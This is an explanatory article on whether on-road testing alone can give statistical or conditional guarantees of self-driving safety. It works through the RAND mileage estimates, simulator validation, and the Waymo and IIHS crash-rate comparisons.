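# Is On-Road Testing the Only Route to Guaranteed Performance Bounds for Self-Driving Systems?

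## The claim and what counts as a guarantee

An automated driving system (ADS), or self-driving system, is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Several companies already run such vehicles as taxis, and regulators and passengers want to know how often they will crash. To find out, engineers can drive the car on public roads and count its failures, run its software against recordings of earlier drives, test it in a simulator, or prove mathematically that certain crashes cannot happen under stated conditions. Some engineers hold that only road testing can show, with a stated confidence, how often the system will fail.

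### The system and the conditions it drives in

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, defines an ADS as a system that can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, braking, monitoring the surroundings and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination or scheduling the trip.

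Most developers divide this work among components. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft, describes the usual arrangement. In perception, neural networks turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into the positions and sizes of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Prediction uses a few seconds of observed movement to forecast where those road users will go. Planning chooses the car's path, typically by minimising a cost function in which engineers have weighed comfort, distance to other vehicles and traffic rules. Control then converts the path into steering and speed commands. In some newer "end-to-end" designs, a learned model replaces some or all of this chain and goes from sensor data to driving decisions (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving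 Systems Testing*, 2026).

The division between perception and planning matters for testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, argues that engineers can check perception offline, against large sets of sensor data with known correct answers. Planning is harder to check this way because other people respond to what the car does. A car that edges into a junction changes the behaviour of the oncoming driver, and no fixed recording contains that driver's response. The paper points out that human learners take their driving test in traffic for the same reason. Much of the appeal of road testing comes from this difficulty. An end-to-end system is even harder to assess, since it may not clearly separate perception from planning.

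Developers design each self-driving system for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. A taxi service's domain might be the streets of one city, at speeds below 70 km/h, when it isn't snowing. A failure rate means little unless we know which domain it applies to.

Exposure is the mix of situations a vehicle meets and how often it meets each. It can differ greatly between two fleets in the same domain if one drives mostly at three in the morning and the other at rush hour. Test results carry over to service only if the exposure matches. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a developer could pile up "low value" miles on empty roads, where the planner has no other road users to deal with. Even under any ordinary mix, most driving is uneventful. Jain and colleagues put crashes in the United States at roughly five per million miles.

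### Two kinds of guarantee

A performance bound is a stated limit on how often or how badly a system fails, such as "fewer than one death per 100 million miles". Sources disagree on where to set it. The European Commission uses "unreasonable risk" to mean an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which puts the limit at the level of human driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will demand far more of machines. They take the human rate of fatal accidents to be about one per million hours of driving and ask for one per billion. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives a required level of about one failure per hundred million hours. Stricter bounds are harder to show by any method, so an argument about whether road testing can "guarantee performance" needs to specify the bound.

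The word "guarantee" is also ambiguous. A *statistical guarantee* is a performance bound inferred from observed data, with a stated confidence level and sampling assumptions. It has the form "with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below p".

Suppose a self-driving shuttle makes 3,000 trips between a railway station and a hospital without clipping a kerb. If its true rate were one clipped kerb per 1,000 trips, the probability of this record would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. The operator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the shuttle clips a kerb on fewer than one trip in 1,000. The 95% describes the method, in that a shuttle with a rate of one in 1,000 or worse would pass this test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular shuttle meets the bound. To calculate that probability, the operator would also need a prior confidence, which is the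 probability an assessor gives to the claim before the road test.

The calculation is valid only if the trips are independent of one another and typical of later service, the software stays the same throughout, and somebody notices every clipped kerb. If all 3,000 trips took place in summer, the bound does not cover ice in January. The calculation also does not explain why the shuttle stays off the kerb.

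A *conditional guarantee* is a performance bound proved to hold whenever stated assumptions about the vehicle, its sensors and other road users are true. It has the form "no collision of this type if these assumptions hold".

A self-driving car is following another car in the same lane, both at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). We assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², and that the self-driving car holds its speed for at most half a second before braking at 6 m/s² or more. In the worst case, the front car stops in 25 metres and the self-driving car in about 43. Under these assumptions, a gap of 19 metres rules out a rear-end collision, and proving this requires no road testing. On wet leaves, where the brakes might manage only 4 m/s², the self-driving car needs 60 metres to stop. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply there because the braking assumption is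 false.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues seek a guarantee of this second form for driving in general: that a car will never cause a crash. No car can be guaranteed never to be in one, because a car with traffic on every side cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

A conditional guarantee contains no failure rate. Deriving one requires knowing how often the assumptions fail on the roads in question. If the braking assumptions fail on one trip in 10,000, then rear-end collisions of this type happen on at most one trip in 10,000. But a figure for how often brakes underperform is a statistical claim that has to come from observation.

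### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Most published statements about road testing make a weaker claim than that it is the only route to guaranteed performance bounds. Jain and colleagues, for example, criticize the industry's reliance on road testing, which they blame for slow progress. They want to move most evaluation into a simulator that learns from recorded drives, and to keep road tests mainly for verifying the simulator. Two of their remarks look like the stronger claim when read together: that road testing "provides the highest possible realism", and that because self-driving cars are expensive, a developer's budget limits both the pace of its work and the "statistical performance guarantees" it can reach.

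Chang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation*, call road testing "the most direct way" to evaluate a self-driving car in the real world. They add that it is expensive and slow, and that it makes direct evaluation in safety-critical situations hard. In 2016 the policy research organisation RAND called test-driving in real traffic "perhaps the most logical way" to assess safety.

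Other papers come closer to the claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes operation in real traffic as "a necessary part" of the assessment, and recommends combining it with evidence from development and verification. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) uses the word "indispensable". Both statements imply that road testing is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

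The closest published version of the strong claim is in Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, which calls test-driving in real traffic "the only surefire way" to evaluate reliability. The phrase is the reporter's paraphrase of Nidhi Kalra, an information scientist at RAND. In the quotation that follows, Kalra warns that anyone waiting for companies to do enough test-driving "could wait until the next millennium", which implies that nobody can act on the claim.

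*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) reports that most companies validate their systems by sending out a fleet with safety drivers, who take over when the car drives incorrectly. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) found that people who build these systems regard on-road testing as critical, yet only a small portion of them had done any over long distances. In real-world tests, 78% of survey participants said they measure generalisability, meaning whether the system performs as well in scenes it has not encountered before, and 63% said they measure the passenger's experience. Robustness to interference and response speed came next. None of these is a crash rate, so it seems that many who consider road testing essential were using it to find faults rather than to collect a statistical guarantee.

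Regulators have not adopted the strong claim either. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved global rules for automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate sound design and validation through "simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials", and must keep monitoring performance after deployment. The rules are not yet binding everywhere. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties to the relevant treaty have six months to respond, and the draft regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

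The strong version is therefore an inference from these statements. To get from "highest realism" to "only route", one must also assume that less realistic tests support no guarantee at all and that a conditional guarantee does not count as a guarantee. Jain and colleagues do not assert either of these, and neither do Chang and colleagues.

### Sufficient, necessary, or both

The claim that only road testing can guarantee performance combines two questions, whether road miles are sufficient for a guarantee and whether they are necessary. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other.

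There are serious doubts that on-road testing is sufficient. Lambertenghi and colleagues state that it cannot establish on its own that a system is acceptably safe. Showing with statistical confidence that a system matches the human fatality rate would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, software changes can require fresh evidence, and testing exposes the public to the failures it is meant to find. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* adds that safety mechanisms may mask the model's true performance. For example, if a safety driver brakes early and prevents a crash, that crash is missing from the data. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* argues that no existing test method can deliver the required guarantees unless developers design their systems to be testable, and it doubts that end-to-end systems can meet this condition. If it is right on both points, on-road testing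 cannot provide those guarantees for end-to-end systems either.

The case for necessity does not depend on any of this. It runs as follows:

1. A performance bound is a statement about what will happen on real roads.
2. Every method other than driving there puts a model in place of some part of the world.
3. A model can differ from the world in ways that change the result of the test.
4. Nobody can find such a difference by working inside the model.
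5. So somebody has to check the model against the world.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a simulated test as relying on models of the road, the traffic, the sensors and the vehicle's dynamics, each of them an approximation. A replayed drive assumes other people would repeat their recorded movements whatever the car did, and a proof rests on assumptions too. For step 3, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the reality gap, the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real one, can mislead. The simulation can be easier than reality, which creates false confidence, or it can produce failures of its own, which lead engineers to look for faults the car does not have.

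Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Science News the plainest argument for step 4: "What about the scenarios they didn't know [to simulate]?" Chris Gerdes, who directs automotive research at Stanford, made a similar point on a panel of the American road safety regulator. According to Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*, a commentary in favour of permissive testing rules, he said his team would not know how wrong their models are without validation on public roads.

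The check in step 5 can take more than one form. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, distinguishes direct from indirect evaluation. Direct evaluation compares the statistics of simulated conditions with those of real data. Indirect evaluation tests whether a system's performance degrades in simulated conditions as it does in real ones. Both need real data.

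Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that validating a simulator once may not be enough. Suppose a simulator predicts the crash probability of some driving software to within one in a billion. The developer then installs new software which, with a probability of one in a hundred million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old software never provoked that reaction, so the simulator may well not model it. The simulator can therefore be accurate for the old software but miss a crash risk in the new software ten times larger than its margin of error. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself. The example proves only that accuracy for one version does not guarantee accuracy for the next. A simulator whose virtual drivers respond realistically to a wide range of manoeuvres might still be accurate for new software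 in most cases. Road testing has the same limitation, because miles driven by the old software would not have revealed the new fault either.

Road testing also relies on a model. Deriving a statistical guarantee from a test record requires assuming that the test period resembles future service, which is a model of exposure. This model is much simpler than a simulator's, but it can still be wrong.

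The argument also falls short of the claim it is supposed to support, because it shows only that some observations of the real world are needed, not that they must be miles driven on public roads by the finished system. Brake tests on a wet track and recordings from cars with human drivers are observations of the world too. Chris Urmson, co-founder of the self-driving company Aurora, told the same panel that developers work in a loop. They gather sensor data from human-driven cars, run it through simulators to amplify the tricky situations, and then return the software to public roads for validation. In the Reason Foundation account, Urmson's case for the last stage rested largely on efficiency, and an official from the American defence research agency DARPA said that limited resources make testing without real driving extremely difficult. Those reasons are practical, while Gerdes's is one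 of principle, but his calls only for enough road driving to measure a model's errors.

The answer depends on how much driving it takes to validate a simulator well enough to support a strict bound. If a modest amount is enough, road testing is necessary but need not supply most of the evidence. But if each new version of the software needs a check as large as the original road test, the simulator saves no driving, and the strong claim is close to true for statistical guarantees.

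## How many test miles a statistical guarantee takes

A statistical guarantee takes the fewest miles when the fleet never fails during its test. Suppose a car has the same probability p of a failure on every mile, and what happens on one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of covering n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants confidence C makes n so large that a car with failure rate p would get through with probability 1 − C at most. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

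n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3, so the formula reduces to n ≈ 3/p. The hospital shuttle's figure of 3,000 trips comes from this rule. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the same two multiples for industrial safety software in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015).

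Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. The required mileage falls quickly as the event becomes more common. The fleet needs 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which occur 190 times per 100 million.

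Kalra and Paddock convert miles into years by imagining a fleet of 100 cars that drive around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet covers about 22 million miles a year. It would need 12.5 years to drive the test miles required for deaths, two months for injuries and one month for crashes.

These totals depend on the confidence level and on the human crash rate used as a benchmark. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. That would cut the test for deaths to about 64 million miles, but a car no safer than human drivers would then pass half the time. At 99% confidence, the test requires over 420 million miles. The benchmark also changes from year to year. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put the American rate for 2024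 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the total at 95% confidence to about 250 million miles.

The failure-free test requires the fewest miles but is hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car 20% safer has a 9% chance. To have an even chance of passing, the car must be more than four times as safe as the benchmark. If one death occurs, the test can still support the same bound, but the fleet must drive about 435 million miles in total.

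A clean record is unrealistic for common events such as crashes. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and was involved in 11 crashes, two with injuries. According to RAND's press release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), no developer had logged more autonomous miles at that time. Even 10 million miles without a death would have supported an upper bound no lower than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

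### What RAND calculated for cars that sometimes fail

Kalra and Paddock next ask how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20% at 95% confidence. With x observed failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures.

A fleet with the human death rate would therefore have to drive until about 96 people had died, which takes 8.8 billion miles. The required number of deaths is the same however safe the car is, so a safer car has to drive further to reach it. A fleet with half the human death rate would need nearly 18 billion miles for the same precision.

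Their third question is how far the fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers if its true rate is 20% lower. The table gives their answers to all three questions and the number of years the imagined fleet of 100 cars would need.

| Question, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles without failure to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
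| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Other authors often quote 5 billion miles for the third question instead of 11 billion. Both numbers are in the RAND study, but they are based on different levels of statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real improvement.

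Over 5 billion miles, the expected number of deaths is about 54 for human drivers and about 43 for a fleet that is 20% safer. To rule out luck at 95% confidence, the fleet must have about 43 deaths or fewer. But 43 is only the average for such a fleet, so a fleet that really is 20% safer would fail the test about half the time, which means the test has a power of 50%. Over 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 124 and 99. That gap is large enough compared with the random scatter that the fleet passes four times in five.

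*SCEML* (Schütt, Braun and colleagues, 2021), a paper on describing test scenarios, quotes the lower total as "almost 8 billion kilometers" and 225 years. It mentions neither the 20% improvement nor the power, so a reader could assume that any comparison with human drivers requires that much driving. The required distance also depends on the statistical test. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) also aims for 80% power but uses a two-sided test, which allows for the car being worse than human drivers as well as better. Using a two-sided test in RAND's formula raises 11 billion miles to about 14 billion.

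The number of miles depends most on how much safer the car is assumed to be. For a car only 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for their fleet. They also point out that answering a different policy question could take fewer miles. A regulator might accept a car that is at most slightly worse than human drivers, while expecting it to be better, and could then use a non-inferiority test.

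RAND's estimate of the years needed is easier to dispute than its estimate of the miles. In a December 2025 online discussion of the RAND study among system-safety engineers, Jones (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) called the 400-year figure "just silly". He proposed instead that 100,000 cars each drive an hour a day, 250 days a year, which would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and real fleets are now larger than the one RAND assumed. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the taxi company Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026.

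But a fleet of 100,000 cars is already on sale, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before release. A larger fleet also reaches the 96 deaths sooner without reducing their number, because this method measures the death rate by counting deaths.

### Why safer roads need longer tests

German statistics show how the required distance depends on where the car drives. In 2012 the police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion kilometres of driving, or one per 210 million kilometres. By the rule of three, a test without a fatal accident would have to cover about 630 million kilometres. A car twice as safe as human drivers would probably have a fatal accident before then. For a roughly even chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers, it would have to drive about 2.1 billion kilometres, ten times the average distance between fatal accidents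 for human drivers, and would probably have about five fatal accidents.

On the German motorway, the average distance between fatal accidents is 662 million kilometres, so the same test takes 6.62 billion. Human drivers have so few fatal accidents there that a self-driving car needs three times as many kilometres to show that it does better, even though motorways have no oncoming traffic, crossings or pedestrians and developers have often seen them as a natural place to begin. The test is shorter on roads where human drivers have fatal accidents more often.

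### Whether millions of miles can be enough

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes that the totals run into billions of miles. He objects to the figures from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo because all three rest on the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. He proposes instead dividing the automated fleet's rate of fatal crashes by that of conventional cars, and passing the fleet once the upper 95% confidence limit of this ratio falls below one. He applies this criterion to fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes, in the spirit of "Vision Zero", the policy goal of eliminating road deaths. He finds that the miles required are "only in the millions" for fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion for Sweden.

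Most of the disagreement arises because RAND and Young answer different questions. RAND's billions of miles are for showing a 20% improvement. Its figure for a fleet without deaths is 275 million, which is also "in the millions". Young's criterion needs somewhat fewer miles because he uses a method called mid-P, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For a fleet with no fatal crashes, that lowers the multiple from 3 to 2.3. With a human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the test would take about 210 million miles. However, a car no safer than human drivers would have a 10% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, twice the usual 5%.

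Young is right that the Gaussian approximation fails for small counts, but this does little to support the smaller mileage totals. Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only above about 30 expected failures, and their 20% comparison involves 43 or more. Where the counts are small, their formula makes the test too short. For a car twice as safe as human drivers, it gives about 500 million miles for an even chance of success, while an exact calculation gives about 840 million.

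The Swedish result arises because Swedish drivers have so few fatal crashes that even an excellent automated fleet must drive very far to show that it is safer. Young's finding is therefore best read as applying to fleets that are far safer than the human drivers around them. On roads with an average human safety record, such a fleet can show its advantage within some hundreds of millions of miles, but a fleet that is only modestly safer cannot. Nobody knows before the test which kind of fleet is being tested.

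The website Driverless Future raised a second objection in 2016. RAND's Kalra and Paddock divide deaths by miles, although one crash can kill several people and the number killed depends on more than the driver. In 2015 there were 35,091 deaths on American roads and 32,166 fatal crashes. The objection is sound, but counting crashes lowers the human rate only to 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and raises the required failure-free distance to 291 million miles, an increase of less than a tenth.

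A third unit, the number of vehicles in fatal crashes, shortens the test. In their paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues argue that neither deaths nor crashes can be compared with the record of a fleet, which counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars counts as one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. The matching benchmark is the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile driven. If the average fatal crash involved one and a half vehicles, the benchmark would be about 1.5 per 100 million miles, and the failure-free test would take about 195 million miles.

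The length of the test also depends on which vehicles the human benchmark includes. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, and Kalra and Paddock note that leaving them out would make the benchmark stricter and the test longer. For crashes without deaths, their correction for underreporting raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles and shortens the failure-free test from 1.6 million miles to about 0.8 million. Kalra and Paddock treat the benchmark as exactly known to get the smallest possible totals. A proper test would account for the benchmark's uncertainty and take longer.

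### Bounds stricter than the human record

Engineers in other fields met this problem long before self-driving taxis existed. For civil airliners, the requirement most often quoted is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to verify such a figure by running the system and waiting for failures. They took a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is still far too few for a reliable estimate.

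Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line to predict the reliability of the repaired program. For one experimental program, the line reached the required level only after 23 faults were fixed, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repairing software brings diminishing returns. Testing reveals frequent faults first, so each repair removes a rarer fault than the last and improves the program less. In data from a military command system, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th.

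They also say that if a program has run for a time t without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion of it should give it an even chance of running for another t without failing. To be 50% sure that the program will run for a billion hours without failing, such an observer must first see it do so for a billion hours. Only strong evidence from other sources, available before the test begins, can reduce the test time needed.

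At RAND's assumed speed of 25 miles per hour, the human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours. This is about 270 times less demanding than the aircraft standard, so a large taxi fleet might be able to demonstrate it by driving. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a bound of one fatal accident per billion hours. Testing that bound would take 3 billion hours, or 75 billion miles, without a failure, and RAND's fleet of 100 cars would need over 3,400 years to drive that far. Road testing, however realistic, cannot guarantee this bound in any useful time.

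Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, regrets that the RAND study cites neither of the 1993 papers, since it reaches the same conclusion as both. He thinks none of the study's questions or calculations are out of date.

### The four assumptions behind the mileage

Like the shuttle's bound, all of these figures assume a constant failure rate, independent miles, test conditions that match those in service, and unchanged software. If any assumption is false, the fleet can drive the full distance without establishing the bound.

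Applying a test's result to later driving assumes a constant failure rate, because the test measures only the average rate over its own duration. Suppose a fleet of new cars drives 275 million miles without a death, and after three years its cameras lose contrast and its brakes respond more slowly. The bound on the death rate applies to new cars, and extending it to older cars requires test miles driven by older cars. Butler and Finelli observe that when the failure probability changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period of interest, which multiplies the testing required.

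The bound assumes that the test miles are independent, but a hundred cars that follow one another around the same circuit in the same weather meet nearly the same situations. If ten such miles provide no more information than one, 275 million miles are worth only 27.5 million, and the bound is ten times weaker. A hidden common cause is more dangerous, because it can make many cars fail at once. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly, which showed that all its failure-free hours had depended on the satellite signal.

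**Representative exposure.** Suppose only 1% of the 275 million death-free miles were driven at night in the rain, but the service will drive 20% of its miles in those conditions. The fleet has covered 2.75 million rainy night miles, which support an upper bound of 109 deaths per 100 million miles for that kind of driving. The record is therefore compatible with a death rate of about 22 per 100 million miles for the whole service, 20 times the bound that 275 million representative miles would support.

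Such shifts happen. Scanlon and colleagues report that one company in San Francisco first tested in areas where human drivers crash less often than in the county as a whole. After its commercial launch, the cars moved to denser districts, and the human crash rate for the places they drove rose to more than 30% above the county's. Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter still, and require the inputs in service to have the same distribution as those in the test. Their example is a program that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a certain combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in the new application, the program will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

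Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. On a strict reading, every new version starts again at zero miles. If RAND's fleet received an update each month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles, enough to bound its death rate at roughly 164 per 100 million miles. Methods that combine evidence address whether one version's miles can count partly toward the next.

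Testers also have to record every failure, a condition that Ladkin and Littlewood call perfect failure detection. Deaths get recorded almost automatically, but minor damage such as a scraped bumper can go unrecorded. When a safety driver takes over, analysts have to judge whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

A statistical guarantee from road testing is also conditional, because it depends on these assumptions and a record without deaths cannot confirm them. A fleet whose risk is the same everywhere and a fleet whose risk is concentrated in a few rare situations can both drive 275 million miles without a death. Testers have to support the assumptions with other evidence, such as logs of where and when the cars drove, inspections of older vehicles and records of each software change.

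Engineers disagree about how useful the RAND calculation is when its assumptions are in doubt. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the RAND paper dated and lists threats to any such result, including frequent software updates, a changing environment and companies' freedom to choose a flattering human baseline. Strigini, quoted by Jones, agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation. If a developer has too few miles to support a safety claim even when every mile counts in full, the claim fails regardless of the effects of rain or software updates.

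## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Waymo, the taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has now driven almost as far as RAND's failure-free test for deaths requires. Its latest crash figures as of early December, published on 24 September 2026, cover 271 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June. Waymo reports that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%.

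The 841 is an estimate, the difference between the about 1,024 injury crashes expected over that distance under Waymo's human benchmark and the about 183 its cars had. Most of the disagreement about the result is over how to calculate that benchmark.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo starts with state police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because the comparison covers surface streets. Like Scanlon and colleagues, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.

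The next step adjusts for location. Human drivers crash more often per mile in dense districts, where taxis spend much of their time. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. The benchmark for a fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown would be 4.4, even if the citywide rate were 3.

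Waymo also corrects its injury-crash benchmark for crashes that drivers never report to the police. It uses a federal estimate that 32% go unreported, which raises the benchmark by almost half. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Data on Waymo's own crashes come from reports that every operator of an ADS must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone involved reports an injury, whether they were inside or outside the Waymo car and whoever was at fault. For the most severe category, Waymo requests the police report and includes the crash if the report records an incapacitating injury or a death. The counts exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or it was stationary in a proper parking space. Police data also leave out such vehicles.

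| Outcome, 271 million miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and they do not account for uncertainty in the benchmark.

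The interval is widest for serious crashes because there were only three, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, a gap that chance alone cannot plausibly explain. Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, which the company reports as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

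The advantage also differs by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

Earlier releases gave similar results. In March, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave reductions of 92% for serious crashes, 83% for airbag deployments and 82% for injuries over 170 million miles. In June, Waymo reported 94%, 82% and 82% over 220 million miles. Each release includes all the miles of the one before, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

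### The insurance institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They used the same federal crash reports, from July 2021 to December 2024, but treated them differently.

The researchers removed duplicates from the 1,692 records in the files, which left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or no real crash had happened. Some of the dropped incidents involved a parking gate's arm hitting the car. They read the written account of each of the remaining 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved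 Waymo cars without a human driver.

Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again without freeways, had a rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 3.48 for human drivers. That is 3% higher in the paper and 4% higher in the public summary, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But the Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. By the exact Poisson method, the true rate could be from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

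To account for unreported human crashes, Waymo adds an estimate of them to the human figures, while Teoh and colleagues remove minor crashes from Waymo's figures and leave the police figures unchanged. Teoh and colleagues also compare Waymo with a whole urban region, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo did not operate. Waymo weights its benchmark toward the streets its cars use.

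Teoh and colleagues had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police, and they regard this as perhaps their study's main limitation. They set aside 308 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars as too minor. Had they counted all 372, Waymo's crash rate would have been about 80% higher than the human one. But even to match the human rate, about 139 of the 308 would have to be reportable. An error that large seems unlikely, because the researchers counted every "maybe" as a "yes", and the federal files mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor, compared with 68% of those they judged reportable.

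In San Francisco, the study found a reduction of only 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this, and the study's figures support that explanation. Injury crashes make up more than half of police-reported crashes among human drivers there, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police records probably miss many crashes without injury. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% below the human rate, but that is based on only five Waymo crashes.

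### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. It says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category.

An upper limit is still easy to calculate. The multiple of 3 for a failure-free test rises to 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8 after one, two or three fatal crashes. Dividing by 271 million miles gives these one-sided 95% limits:

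| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
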